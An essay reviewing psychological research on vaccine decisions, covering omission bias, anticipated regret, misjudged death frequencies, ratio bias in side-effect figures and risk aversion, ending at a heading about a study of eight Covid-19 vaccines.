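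The researchers mailed 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and received 103 back. They asked what people believed about the vaccine and the disease, whether they had vaccinated or would vaccinate their children, and how they would answer test questions about acts and omissions. The 43 respondents who had refused the vaccine or intended to were more likely than the rest to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias, and this difference remained (p = 0.004) when the researchers compared people who held the same beliefs about the danger.

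So mistaken beliefs about risk did not account for all of the refusals. But 41% of the respondents were refusers, far more than among parents in general, and about half of the people who received the questionnaire did not reply. The survey can show that refusing the vaccine and judging harm by omission to be less bad went together among readers who had followed the controversy, but it is very weak evidence of how common either was. It also can't show which came first, because a parent who refused the vaccine years earlier, for whatever reason, has a motive to agree with that judgment afterwards.

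Later research strengthens the evidence for the link. *Nudging Immunity*, a 2019 paper on the ethics of vaccinating children by default, describes a study by Marco DiBonaventura and Gretchen Chapman in which adults imagined a 10% chance of catching a disease. A substantial proportion rejected a vaccine with a 9% or lower chance of causing the same disease. Those who showed more of this bias were less likely to take a free and convenient flu vaccine in real life.

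*When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias trusted medical providers less and gave vaccination a lower priority. They expected to feel more to blame if their child suffered a side effect, and less to blame if the child caught a preventable disease, and these expectations accounted for the pattern.

### Connolly and Reb's objections

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that nobody had shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not necessarily be a bias. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks. A clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate.

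When the risks are equal, the child's safety gives no reason to choose either way, so if people generally preferred inaction, most should have refused the vaccine. Only a minority did, which is strong evidence against the idea that people typically lean towards omission. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because some of those who refused may have had the bias, and some who vaccinated may have been influenced by their everyday belief that vaccines are good.

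Connolly and Reb also criticised the 1990 experiments for asking people the highest death rate they would accept. Answering requires people to weigh probabilities against the badness of outcomes in their heads, which most of us never do. Two further experiments showed how such measures could make it look as if a majority opposed vaccination. When Connolly and Reb asked people to compare the seriousness of disease symptoms with that of identical side effects, 60% rated them equal and only 8% rated the side effects worse.

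Baron had already collected data that support part of this criticism. In *The effect of normative beliefs on anticipated emotions*, Baron (1992) gave 120 people, mostly students, a fixed choice between a flu that killed 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that killed 5. Ninety-eight said they should vaccinate, and 88 of the 119 who answered the next question thought they actually would. So roughly a fifth to a quarter leaned against a vaccine that halved the risk of death. That minority is sizeable, but much smaller than an average limit of 5.5 suggests.

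According to Connolly and Reb, the choices were driven by anticipated regret, the regret that people expect to feel if their decision turns out badly. Some people expected to feel worse if the vaccine harmed the child than if the disease did, and they refused the vaccine. Those who expected the opposite vaccinated. Few people mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices.

Interviews with parents fit this account. In *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations*, interviewers asked parents whether it would be worse for a child to die from an immunisation they had chosen or from a disease they could have prevented. Most said death from the disease would be worse, whether or not they had immunised their own children. Only a few disagreed, including one who doubted they could live with having "introduced foreign substances" into a healthy child.

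Regret is strongly linked to vaccination. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants and found a correlation of 0.50 between anticipated regret and the intention to act. *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret* (Reb and Connolly, 2007) cites a 2004 study of childhood immunisation by Abigail Wroe and colleagues, in which regret explained 57% of the variation in parents' decisions and demographic characteristics explained 1%.

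These figures may overstate the support for the theory. Someone who has concluded that a vaccine is worthwhile will expect to regret skipping it, so a question about regret may partly measure the decision it is meant to explain. Experiments that change how much regret people anticipate are better evidence, but they are fewer and their results are less consistent. In *The Effect of Anticipated Regret on Flu Vaccination Campaigns*, Marcatto, Detela and Ferrante gave 110 people either a standard flu leaflet or one that evoked regret over not being vaccinated. The second leaflet raised both regret and the intention to vaccinate. *Anticipated Affect That Encourages or Discourages Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reports that two experiments on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine also succeeded. *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect*, a review of Covid-19 vaccination,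 includes one such experiment, which had no significant effect.

### Baron and Ritov's reply

Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, accepted that some people have the opposite tendency, an action bias. Their new data still showed omission bias with what they considered appropriate methods. They also found a preference for whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain the results. Their data suggested that people distinguish mostly between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly, and less between moving and keeping still. This fits the 1990 result for the vaccine that sometimes fails, where the parent acts but the flu causes the death.

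They also argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it. This seems right for vaccine hesitancy. Few American parents call themselves anti-vaccine, so a tendency that most people lack could still explain many refusals. For the same reason, an average across students is not much use, whichever way it leans, because it doesn't show whether refusers have the bias more than other people do. The whooping cough survey made that comparison, but its sample was small and unusual.

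Regret and omission bias can also be compatible explanations. A parent may expect more regret after a vaccine injury than after an equally bad illness because the parent would have caused the injury. That parent has omission bias, and regret is the mechanism. The two explanations make different predictions for parents who expect more regret from doing nothing, and Connolly and Reb showed that there are many such parents.

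### Two tests from 2020

Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani tested whether a symptom seems worse when a vaccine causes it (*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, 2020). They asked 202 British and American women to imagine a sick one-year-old. Half read that they had vaccinated the child and that the symptoms were side effects. The other half read that they had not vaccinated the child, who had the disease. Everyone rated 24 symptoms, such as vomiting, wheezing and bleeding, from very mild to very severe. After two minutes of easy sums, they were unexpectedly asked to recall as many of the symptoms as they could.

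The two groups gave almost identical severity ratings and remembered the symptoms about equally well. Women with negative attitudes to vaccines did not rate or recall side effects differently either. With about 100 women in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The test of attitudes was even weaker. Half of the women had reported anti-vaccine views beforehand, but many of them gave much more favourable answers during the experiment, possibly because they had exaggerated their views to qualify for it.

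Jiménez and colleagues were sceptical that omission bias affects vaccination at all, and they called for a re-examination of the older findings. Their own result does not justify that much doubt, because the researchers assigned the decision about vaccination and the women did not weigh one risk against another. A mother can think that vomiting is equally unpleasant whatever causes it and still feel much worse about having brought it on. The result does count against the idea that vaccine fears spread because people find side effects more severe and more memorable than the same symptoms of a disease.

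Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the moral-judgement experiment on which the idea of omission bias rests. In the original, by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), a tennis player called John hopes to win a final by making his opponent ill. The opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Ten of the 33 original participants thought recommending it was worse, and none thought saying nothing was worse.

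The 313 participants in the replication each read only one ending, so they could not compare the two. They also read one version of a second story, in which a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Participants rated the harmful act more immoral than the harmful silence, by 0.45 standard deviations in the first story and 0.47 in the second. They also judged the act more intentional and more clearly the cause of the harm.

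This is good evidence that people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. But John wants his opponent to fall ill, and no parent deciding about a vaccine wants that for their child. The participants were judging strangers and had no risks to compare. Contrary to the usual expectation, participants in the replication thought that the person who stayed silent would feel slightly more regret. They may have thought that someone willing to harm another person by acting was unlikely to feel sorry afterwards, which again has little to do with parents.

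### Whether causing harm is worse than allowing it

Ritov and Baron accept that people usually have good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Someone who causes harm by acting usually knows more about it, intends it more and makes more effort than someone who lets it happen. These differences disappear in the flu scenario, because the parent knows both risks and wants neither outcome. They imagine a choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, all picked at random from the same population. Each member is twice as likely to die if we do nothing, so everyone would want us to act. Anyone who still prefers the omission needs a strong principle to justify the extra deaths.

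Philosophers have proposed such principles, but Ritov and Baron object that they ultimately rest on intuitions about particular cases, and the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute. Spranca and colleagues add the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that John has only a few ways of recommending the dressing but countless ways of not preventing the meal, and that the number of ways to bring something about has no moral importance.

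Baron's 1992 experiment included a case in which the intuition against acting is much stronger. Captors will murder two innocent prisoners unless you kill a third prisoner. Only 29 of the 120 participants thought they should kill, while 98 thought they should vaccinate. Baron admits that there are good arguments against killing here, such as the value of sticking to a rule of never shooting anyone.

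The prisoner would die for the sake of other people, whereas the parent is choosing between two risks to the same child. Someone can believe that killing is much worse than letting die and still vaccinate, because vaccinating does not sacrifice the child for anyone else. This defence of vaccination is weaker when the disease is so rare that the vaccine mainly protects other people's children. It is also weaker for a compulsory vaccination law, which would kill some children who would have survived the flu. The respondents in 1990 gave nearly the same answers for the law as for their own child, so they were probably not drawing this distinction, though only a large difference would have shown up in a group of about 20.

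### A parent's special responsibility

Parents have a special duty not to harm their own child, but they also have a duty to protect the child. A father who watches his daughter drown cannot excuse himself by pointing out that he did nothing. The distinction between causing and allowing harm is most plausible between strangers, who owe each other little help. Parental responsibility therefore seems to be a reason to count deaths from the vaccine and deaths from the flu equally.

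People seem more willing to choose a risky vaccine for others than for themselves. In an online study described in Scientific American, about 2,400 people played a patient, a parent, a doctor or a medical director during a flu outbreak. The flu carried a 10% chance of death and the vaccine a 5% chance. Those playing the parent, doctor or medical director were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those playing the patient. In *Are parents more willing to vaccinate their children than themselves?* (2016), 245 parents considered nine imaginary flu strains and accepted vaccination for their child 61% of the time and for themselves 54% of the time.

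Responsibility can also discourage action if people expect blame only for what they do. A drug regulator who approves a harmful vaccine may face more criticism than one who delays a useful one. Some people saw this in officials' caution over blood clots in 2021.

### Regret as a reason to refuse

A parent might accept all of this and still say that a death from the vaccine would be harder to live with. Decision theory can count that extra guilt as part of the outcome. Let the harm of the child's death be 1, and let *g* be the additional harm from guilt if the vaccine was responsible. With 5 deaths from the vaccine against 10 from the flu, refusing is better only if 5 × (1 + *g*) is greater than 10. That requires *g* to be greater than 1, so the extra guilt would have to be worse than losing the child. Probably few parents would say so on reflection. But when the harm on both sides is a few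 weeks of illness and the risks are nearly equal, a modest amount of guilt could be enough to make refusing reasonable.

Baron objects that the child bears the risk while the parent feels the guilt. People choosing for themselves may consider their own future feelings, but a parent who gives those feelings much weight when choosing for a child is being selfish. This criticism seems fair when the difference in risk is large, but rather severe when it is tiny.

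Guilt may also change once people think about it. Baron asked 63 participants to read an argument for looking at the choice as the child would, caring only about the chance of death and not its cause. Before reading it, 44 said they would feel guiltier if the flu killed the child than if the vaccine did, and afterwards 51 did. The number who thought they would vaccinate rose from 47 to 57. The later answers were predictions on a questionnaire a few minutes after a persuasive text, so they may not be a good guide to how a parent feels when a child has really been injured. *Nudging Immunity* allows that the preference for omissions might survive careful reflection and is "not necessarily irrational".

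Reb and Connolly take a more sympathetic view of regret. They argue that people blame themselves for decisions they cannot justify, so expecting regret can be a sign that a decision needs more thought. In one of their studies, people expected more regret after a careless decision than after a careful one. When participants knew both how carefully a mother had decided and whether her friends and family would have chosen the same, only the care affected how much regret they expected. On this view, a parent who dreads the guilt of a vaccine injury could reduce that guilt by looking into the risks properly, without having to refuse the vaccine.

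What counts as acting also depends on how a country organises vaccination. MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015) points out that where vaccination is the norm and parents must apply for an exemption to refuse it, applying may feel like the act. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog proposes using this by making vaccination routine unless parents intervene. Such a change would not alter the chance that the vaccine or the disease will harm the child. If a form shifts a parent's expected guilt from one option to the other, that guilt is a poor guide to which option is better for the child.

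## Causes of death and side-effect figures: is the difference general or specific to vaccines?

Ritov and Baron told their respondents exactly how many children the flu and the vaccine would kill. Parents deciding about a real vaccine often have to guess how common a harm is, and vaccine sceptics may guess differently from other people. If sceptics overestimate rare dangers of every kind, the difference probably comes from how they judge frequencies, but if they react differently only to figures about vaccines, it probably comes from what they think of vaccines.

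### Guessing how many people die

In *Vaccine skepticism reflects basic cognitive differences in mortality-related event frequency estimation*, LaCour and Davis (2020) asked 158 people how many Americans die each year from various causes, such as emphysema. People who were more sceptical about vaccines gave less accurate estimates and overestimated rare causes more. In a second experiment, 109 people also estimated how often neutral and positive events happen. The more sceptical participants were again less accurate about deaths, but not about the other events. LaCour and Davis suggest that scepticism may arise from a basic difference in how people process events that involve death or unpleasant feelings.

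Most people overestimate rare causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a random American in the next year. They could usually tell when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined. Only 37% knew that lightning killed more people than botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, although the true ratio was 52 to 1.

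Over five experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. Speakers at the Institute of Medicine's workshop called this compression and said that, if it applied to vaccines, people would act as if the rates of rare side effects were higher than the official ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Asking participants to avoid these errors did not help.

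Later data do not support the claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared how people ranked causes of death by frequency with the official rankings, using the 1978 data and later studies in Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the 1978 data. Adding further datasets, including LaCour and Davis's, did not restore the effect. Pachur's other analyses suggest that people base these estimates mostly on deaths among people they know.

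So fear does not seem to distort most people's ranking of causes of death. It could still distort sceptics' ranking, because Pachur did not compare sceptics with anyone else. But LaCour and Davis's explanation works only if sceptics are unusual in this respect, whereas compression affects nearly everyone and sceptics might show more of it.

### Vaccines and the diseases they prevent

McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. LaCour and Davis's rare causes of death included smallpox and measles, which vaccination had wiped out or nearly wiped out in the United States. Someone who believes these diseases still kill many Americans is unlikely to think highly of vaccines, so the questions about deaths partly measure attitudes to vaccines.

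The overlap could be large, because five of the eight rarest causes of death on the 1978 list are smallpox, measles, whooping cough, polio and smallpox vaccination. The other three are botulism, fireworks and poisoning by vitamins. LaCour and Davis used at least half of the causes on that list, and the more of the five vaccine-related causes they kept, the more their measure of overestimating rare deaths depends on beliefs about vaccination.

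Whether the overlap explains the result is less clear. By the break-even formula, a parent who overestimates measles deaths has more reason to vaccinate, because *q* × *d* is larger. The mistake supports refusal only if the parent concludes that the vaccine doesn't work. Overestimating deaths from smallpox vaccination supports refusal directly, because it raises *v*. Repeating the analysis without these items would show how much of the link depends on them.

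The 1978 participants also made mistakes that favoured vaccines. About three-quarters of the students, and 44% of the League members, thought that smallpox was more likely than smallpox vaccination to kill an American. Nobody in the country had died of smallpox since 1949, while vaccination was still killing roughly eight people a year.

### How lack of knowledge can look like fear

People who know little about causes of death will overestimate the rare ones even if they aren't especially afraid of them. Imagine someone who thinks that a typical cause kills about 1,000 Americans a year. When asked about a particular cause, they start from 1,000 and move towards the true number, *T*, by an amount that depends on how much they know. A simple formula for their estimate is

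estimate = *T*^k × 1,000^(1 − k)

where *k* is 1 for someone who knows the exact number and 0 for someone who knows nothing. The table compares a well-informed person (*k* = 0.8), a poorly informed one (*k* = 0.4) and a well-informed person whose fear of death makes every estimate five times as high.

| True deaths a year | Well informed | Poorly informed | Well informed but fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
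| 10 | 25 | 160 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 6,300 | 200,000 |

Poorly informed people and fearful people both overestimate rare causes of death, so either ignorance or fear could explain the overestimation that LaCour and Davis found. Their estimates differ for common causes such as heart disease and cancer, which poorly informed people greatly underestimate and fearful people overestimate. If sceptics underestimate these causes more than other people do, they probably know less, but if they overestimate them, fear is a better explanation.

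The poorly informed person in the table isn't reasoning badly, because someone with little information about a cause does well to guess a typical number. Averages can also exaggerate the error, because a guess can be far too high but can't fall below zero. If five people guess 0, 5, 5, 10 and 480 deaths for a cause that kills 5 people a year, their average is 100, although four of them are within 5 of the true figure.

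A fuller analysis would estimate *k* for each participant and then check whether sceptics' estimates for frightening causes are too high compared with their estimates for equally common but less frightening ones. Pachur's ranks offer another test, because compression alone does not change the order of the causes, as the table shows. In real people, ignorance also scrambles the order, but it should not systematically move frightening causes up the list.

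LaCour and Davis's second experiment makes some kinds of ignorance less likely as an explanation. If sceptics were careless or bad with numbers in general, they should have misjudged the neutral and positive events too. But people can know a lot about everyday events and little about disease. The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. In a group of 109, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. Scepticism could have had a correlation of 0.20 with errors about deaths and 0.17 with errors about other events, and only the first would have been significant.

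McIntosh and colleagues found evidence that people who are more sceptical of vaccines know less about disease. In January 2022 they gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions, mostly on viruses and infection, with a few on probability. People who were neutral about Covid-19 vaccines scored about 13 percentage points lower than people who fully accepted them. However, scepticism accounted for only about 10% of the differences in scores. The study also provides little evidence about firm refusers, because 93% of the participants had been vaccinated.

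The more sceptical participants were also slightly less confident in their answers, contrary to the popular idea that sceptics are ignorant but sure of themselves. McIntosh and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for that idea is a statistical artefact. In one study they describe, 2,043 hospital visitors rated their knowledge of Covid-19 at about 7 out of 10 whatever they scored on a quiz. Subtracting the quiz scores from these nearly constant ratings made the least knowledgeable people look the most overconfident, just as estimates that stay near 1,000 make rare causes look the most exaggerated.

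No direct replication of LaCour and Davis's experiments seems to have appeared. A related study of young American adults, *Cross-sectional associations between psychological traits, and HPV vaccine uptake and intentions*, measured how strongly people react emotionally to rare events. The scores were associated with people's intentions to have the HPV vaccine, but not with whether they had already had it. Vaccinated men scored higher than unvaccinated men, while vaccinated women scored lower than unvaccinated women. These results don't support the simple account that strong reactions to rare events put people off vaccines.

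### Whether wrong estimates lead to refusal

Overestimating rare harms does not automatically favour refusal, because severe harm from the disease is usually rare too. Suppose a poorly informed person with a *k* of 0.4 separately estimated the deaths from a vaccine that kills 10 people and a disease that kills 1,000. Their estimates would be 160 and 1,000, so the disease would seem about six times as deadly as the vaccine instead of 100 times. Like probability weighting, compression narrows the gap between the two risks but never reverses their order.

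A narrower perceived gap can still matter when the person also dislikes causing harm. If the disease is three times as deadly as the vaccine, compression makes it seem only about 1.6 times as deadly. Ritov and Baron's respondents on average treated one death from the vaccine as equivalent to 1.8 deaths from the flu. Someone who weighed deaths that way would accept the vaccine based on the true figures but refuse it based on their own estimates.

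When researchers ask for percentages, people also give very high estimates of the risk from disease. According to *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States*, Americans thought that people under 55 accounted for 43% of Covid-19 deaths, when the true share was 7%, and that 34% of infected people went to hospital, when the true share was 12%. In *The role of generalized trust in COVID-19 vaccine acceptance*, respondents put their own chance of life-threatening Covid-19 within a year at 23% on average. Many answered "50 percent", apparently to mean that they did not know.

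These estimates were only weakly related to willingness to be vaccinated. Respondents who put their risk at 50% were only 5 percentage points more willing than those who put it at zero. If 50% often means "I don't know", the number is a poor measure of belief and is unlikely to predict much. The same doubt applies to estimates of causes of death, because a sceptic who gives a high number for a rare disease may not hold any definite belief about it.

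### Identical risks for vaccines and other medicines

In *Biases in medical decision-making* (2026), Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues surveyed 748 people in Britain in June 2021. Participants read about four invented products: a Covid-19 vaccine, a flu vaccine, a drug for Covid-19 and a drug for high cholesterol. Each was 95% effective and came in four versions, which differed in how many people had received the product and how many had suffered severe side effects. The survey gave participants these figures, so they did not have to guess them. They rated all 16 versions from 1 (very unlikely to take it) to 5 (very likely).

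The four versions had nearly the same side-effect rates for every product. The table shows them for the Covid-19 vaccine and the cholesterol drug, with average ratings calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Severe side effects per million | Covid-19 vaccine: cases | Rating | Cholesterol drug: cases | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 29 in 17.8 million | 3.78 | 13 in 6.1 million | 3.85 |
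| About 15 | 24 in 1.57 million | 3.44 | 10 in 599,000 | 3.33 |
| About 50 | 1,010 in 18.5 million | 2.95 | 270 in 5.63 million | 3.12 |
| About 500 | 1,054 in 2.1 million | 2.56 | 315 in 635,500 | 2.67 |

Participants preferred the lower rate for all four products. The average rating fell by about 1.2 points from the safest version to the riskiest for both the vaccine and the cholesterol drug. This suggests participants were no more sensitive to the vaccine's overall risk than to the drug's.

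The difference lies in which figures participants responded to. Moving from a low to a high number of side effects lowered the rating of the cholesterol drug by 0.67 points. The Covid-19 vaccine lost a further 0.21 points, compared with 0.09 for the Covid-19 drug and a statistically insignificant 0.04 for the flu vaccine. A larger number of recipients, which made the same number of side effects less worrying, raised the rating of the cholesterol drug by 0.52 points. It helped both vaccines less, by 0.18 points for the Covid-19 vaccine and 0.16 for the flu vaccine.

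Cantarella and colleagues interpret this as ratio bias, or denominator neglect, in which people focus on the number of cases and give too little weight to the number of people they come from. They cite a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi in which people thought cancer was riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice the first. Ratio bias would make a widely used vaccine look dangerous, since millions of doses produce many reported cases even when the rate is tiny.

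Most of the drop in ratings between a low and a high number of cases is a reasonable response to a higher rate. When the Covid-19 vaccine's cases rose from 29 to 1,010, the rate rose more than thirtyfold, so anyone using the figures properly would have lowered their rating. The steps between versions are better evidence of whether participants followed the rate or the number of cases. From the second version of the Covid-19 vaccine to the third, the rate rose less than fourfold but the cases jumped from 24 to 1,010, and the rating fell by 0.49. From the third to the fourth, the rate rose ninefold while the cases hardly changed, and the rating fell by only 0.39. For the cholesterol drug, the rating fell by 0.22 and 0.45 over the same two steps. Participants seem to have followed the rate more closely for the drug and the number of cases more closely for the vaccine.

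### Is the extra penalty about vaccines?

The number of cases differed between products, which complicates this comparison. Cantarella and colleagues mention in a footnote that the "low" numbers of side effects were generally higher for the vaccines than for the other products. They use this to strengthen their finding that, in the second version, people rated the Covid-19 vaccine above the cholesterol drug. The vaccine had 24 cases and the drug had 10, so a smaller number of cases cannot explain the preference.

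The footnote does not mention the high numbers, which count against the paper's conclusion. These were 1,010 and 1,054 cases for the Covid-19 vaccine, compared with 270 and 315 for the cholesterol drug. A person who looked only at the number of cases for every product would penalise the vaccine more heavily. The extra penalty could therefore come from a general ratio bias and the vaccine's larger numbers, rather than from anything specific to vaccines.

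That explanation doesn't fit all of the results either. The flu vaccine had 780 and 875 cases, nearly three times as many as the cholesterol drug, but its extra penalty was close to zero. The Covid-19 drug had the fewest cases and still had a small but significant extra penalty.

Cantarella and colleagues also split the extra penalty into a part for vaccines, a part for Covid-19 and a part for the combination. Only the part for Covid-19 was statistically significant. The survey took place when Covid-19 dominated the news, so side effects of anything connected with it may have stood out. Increasing the number of recipients had a weaker effect for both vaccines. This is denominator neglect in the literal sense, but it may not be an error. Even the smaller number of recipients was above 1.5 million for the vaccines, and an increase from 1.6 million to 14 million may reassure people less than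 one from 600,000 to 6 million.

A stronger reaction to a vaccine's side effects might not be a mistake, for two further reasons. Each product came with a list of rare, severe side effects based on real medicines of that kind, so the products differed in the type of harm as well as the number of cases. If the vaccine's list was more frightening, the same rate should have counted for more. The benefits also differ, because a drug for high cholesterol treats a condition the patient already has, whereas a vaccine helps only if the person would otherwise have caught the disease. The participants were 29 years old on average, and a healthy person of that age has relatively little to gain from a flu or Covid-19 vaccine, so a rate of 500 severe side effects per million could reasonably put them off.

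### Confidence in vaccines and anxiety about illness

About two-thirds of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, some of whom would take almost anything and some almost nothing. Cantarella and colleagues used questionnaires to measure two attitudes that might explain these differences, confidence in vaccines and anxiety about Covid-19. More anxious people were more willing to take every product, including the cholesterol drug. When the researchers allowed for both attitudes, most of the differences between products disappeared among people with high confidence in vaccines, but the gap between vaccines and other medicines remained among people with low confidence.

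This suggests that much of the apparent bias comes from people who already distrust vaccines, but it doesn't explain why they react as they do. The confidence questionnaire covers worries about unforeseen side effects and doubts about a vaccine's benefits. People with those worries will rate vaccines lower, so the questionnaire and the ratings partly measure the same thing. LaCour and Davis's study has a similar weakness, because a participant who suspects that doctors miss or hide side effects may read "1,010 cases" as a minimum. The sharper reaction would then come from distrust of the figures and may involve no error in handling them.

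People with low confidence in vaccines and little anxiety about illness were the least likely to take anything, and according to the model, their ratings were much the same whatever the side-effect figures. People with low confidence but high anxiety were strongly averse to high numbers of side effects, particularly for the Covid-19 vaccine. People with high confidence and high anxiety hardly distinguished between the three safer versions.

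These results don't show that the least confident and least anxious people ignore the risk figures. They are predictions for someone at the very bottom of both questionnaires, and few real people score there. For such a person, the model predicts a rating of about 0.7 for the second version of the Covid-19 vaccine, below the lowest possible answer of 1. Someone who has already chosen the lowest rating can't rate a riskier version any lower. Flat ratings might mean that a person ignores probabilities, which Fuławka and colleagues measured more directly in decisions about Covid-19 vaccines, but they might equally mean that the person has already decided or doesn't believe the figures.

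Participants who scored low on an 11-question test of numeracy (skill with numbers) distinguished less clearly between the versions, as the lack-of-knowledge explanation would predict. Those with higher scores also tended to have more confidence in vaccines. But even the highest scorers showed the pattern that Cantarella and colleagues attribute to ratio bias, so mathematical skill does not seem to protect people from it.

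The sample and design limit how far these findings extend. The advertisement invited people who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine, and only 24% of participants had been vaccinated. All the ratings were hypothetical. Each participant also saw all 16 versions, which probably made the denominator easier to use than it is for a person who hears about a single vaccine.

### General caution and vaccination

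Sceptics could also be more cautious than other people about risk in general. Studies that test this have produced widely conflicting results.

*Vaccination and Risk Aversion* (Garrouste, Juet and Samson, 2025) reports that caution can lead people to get vaccinated. It examines the French flu campaign of 2013–14, in which people aged 65 and over received a letter with a leaflet about the dangers of flu and a voucher for a free vaccine. Everyone else paid up to about 9 euros. By comparing people just above and just below 65, the researchers estimated that knowing about the offer raised vaccination by 22 to 25 percentage points. The effect came from people who described themselves as averse to risk. The leaflet had told them that flu was dangerous and the vaccine was safe, so vaccination was the cautious choice. A campaign against the vaccine might have made the same people less likely to get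 it.

Hermanns and Kokot (2026), in *Vaccination decisions under risk*, found that the most cautious and the most daring people were less likely to choose vaccination than those in between. They ran an online game with 2,701 people in seven European countries. Players saw 25 figures, one of them infected, and chose how many to meet. Each healthy contact earned 4 cents, but meeting the infected one wiped out the gains and cost 20 cents. Some players could then buy a vaccine that cut this loss to 5 cents.

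In the game, the vaccine saved players 15 cents if they met the infected figure, and someone who met *k* people had a *k*/25 chance of that. At a price of 2 cents, it was worth buying on average only for players who met at least 4 people. Very cautious players met few people, so they had little to gain from it. Very daring players met many, but they probably cared more about the largest possible win, which the price of the vaccine reduced. The game left out side effects, so it can't show how cautious people react to them.

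Other studies cited by Hermanns and Kokot found no link between Covid-19 vaccination and risk attitudes, whether these were measured with real money or people's descriptions of themselves. One flu study found that risk-averse men were more likely to be vaccinated, but found no such link for women. Another study reported that people who refused or hesitated over a Covid-19 vaccine were less willing to take risks than the fully vaccinated, the opposite of the French result.

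Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that choices between lotteries predict vaccination better than people's descriptions of their own attitude to risk. But the French study used self-descriptions and found a clear effect, while one of the studies that used real money found none. Timing could also matter, because Hermanns and Kokot mention research in which vaccination made people more averse to risk. A survey taken afterwards may therefore partly measure the effect of vaccination.

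Even with perfect measurements, caution would not consistently lead people toward or away from vaccination, since a cautious person may fear either the injection or the infection. Consider a vaccine that seriously injures 1 person in 1,000 and prevents an illness that is one-tenth as bad and would otherwise strike 1 person in 100. The average harm is the same with or without the vaccine, but a cautious person counts the serious injury as more than ten times as bad as the illness and refuses. If the vaccine instead causes a mild illness in 1 person in 100 and prevents a serious injury in 1 in 1,000, the same person accepts. When both harms are equally bad, as in Ritov and Baron's flu scenario, caution makes no difference because only the probabilities matter.

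A parent who thinks the MMR vaccine can cause autism and that measles is a few days of spots is in the first situation, and a parent who thinks of measles as a cause of brain damage is in the second. Differences like this may explain why a study of parents, cited by Guo and colleagues, found almost no relationship between risk aversion and decisions about vaccinating children.

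## Eight Covid-19 vaccines: what people read and how they weigh it

The British survey by Cantarella and colleagues could not show whether people who gave every vaccine the same low rating had taken in the side-effect figures. In April 2022, Fuławka and colleagues asked 1,200 American adults whether they would accept each of eight real Covid-19 vaccines, and recorded which figures they looked at. The evidence about each vaccine was hidden behind labelled boxes on the screen that opened only while the mouse cursor was over them. This is the most direct test available of whether people who oppose vaccination handle risk information differently from everyone else.

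### The task

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, which had already asked them about their attitude to Covid-19 vaccination. They invited 400 people who were against it, 400 who were neutral and 400 who were in favour. They asked about attitudes again at the end of the study and used the later answers, which gave 365 opponents, 373 neutral people and 462 supporters. Someone who has just refused eight vaccines may be more inclined to say "against", so these labels may partly result from the decisions they are meant to explain.

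Each vaccine had twelve boxes, which held three possible side effects, three benefits (protection against infection, severe illness and death) and a probability for each. The brand, country of origin and technology were always visible. People could open any number of boxes, including none, before answering yes or no. They were asked to assume that the figures applied to them personally. Only the Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson vaccines were available in the United States.

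| Vaccine | First side effect listed | Cases per million, as shown | Protection against infection, as shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | Heart muscle inflammation | 16 | 95% |
| Moderna | Heart muscle inflammation | 25 | 96% |
| AstraZeneca | Blood clots | 20 | 78% |
| Johnson & Johnson | Blood clots | 38 (about ten times too high) | 71% |
| Sinovac | Facial paralysis | 50 | 53% |
| Novavax | Severe general discomfort | 63,000 | 90% |
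| CanSino | Severe drowsiness | 42,000 | 58% |
| Bharat Biotech | Fever | 6,700 | 78% |

The first five vaccines in the table each had at least one rare side effect that the researchers classed as extreme. The other three had none, but their listed side effects were far more common. Based on these figures, about 1 in 16 people who receive Novavax would have severe general discomfort.

### The Johnson & Johnson figures

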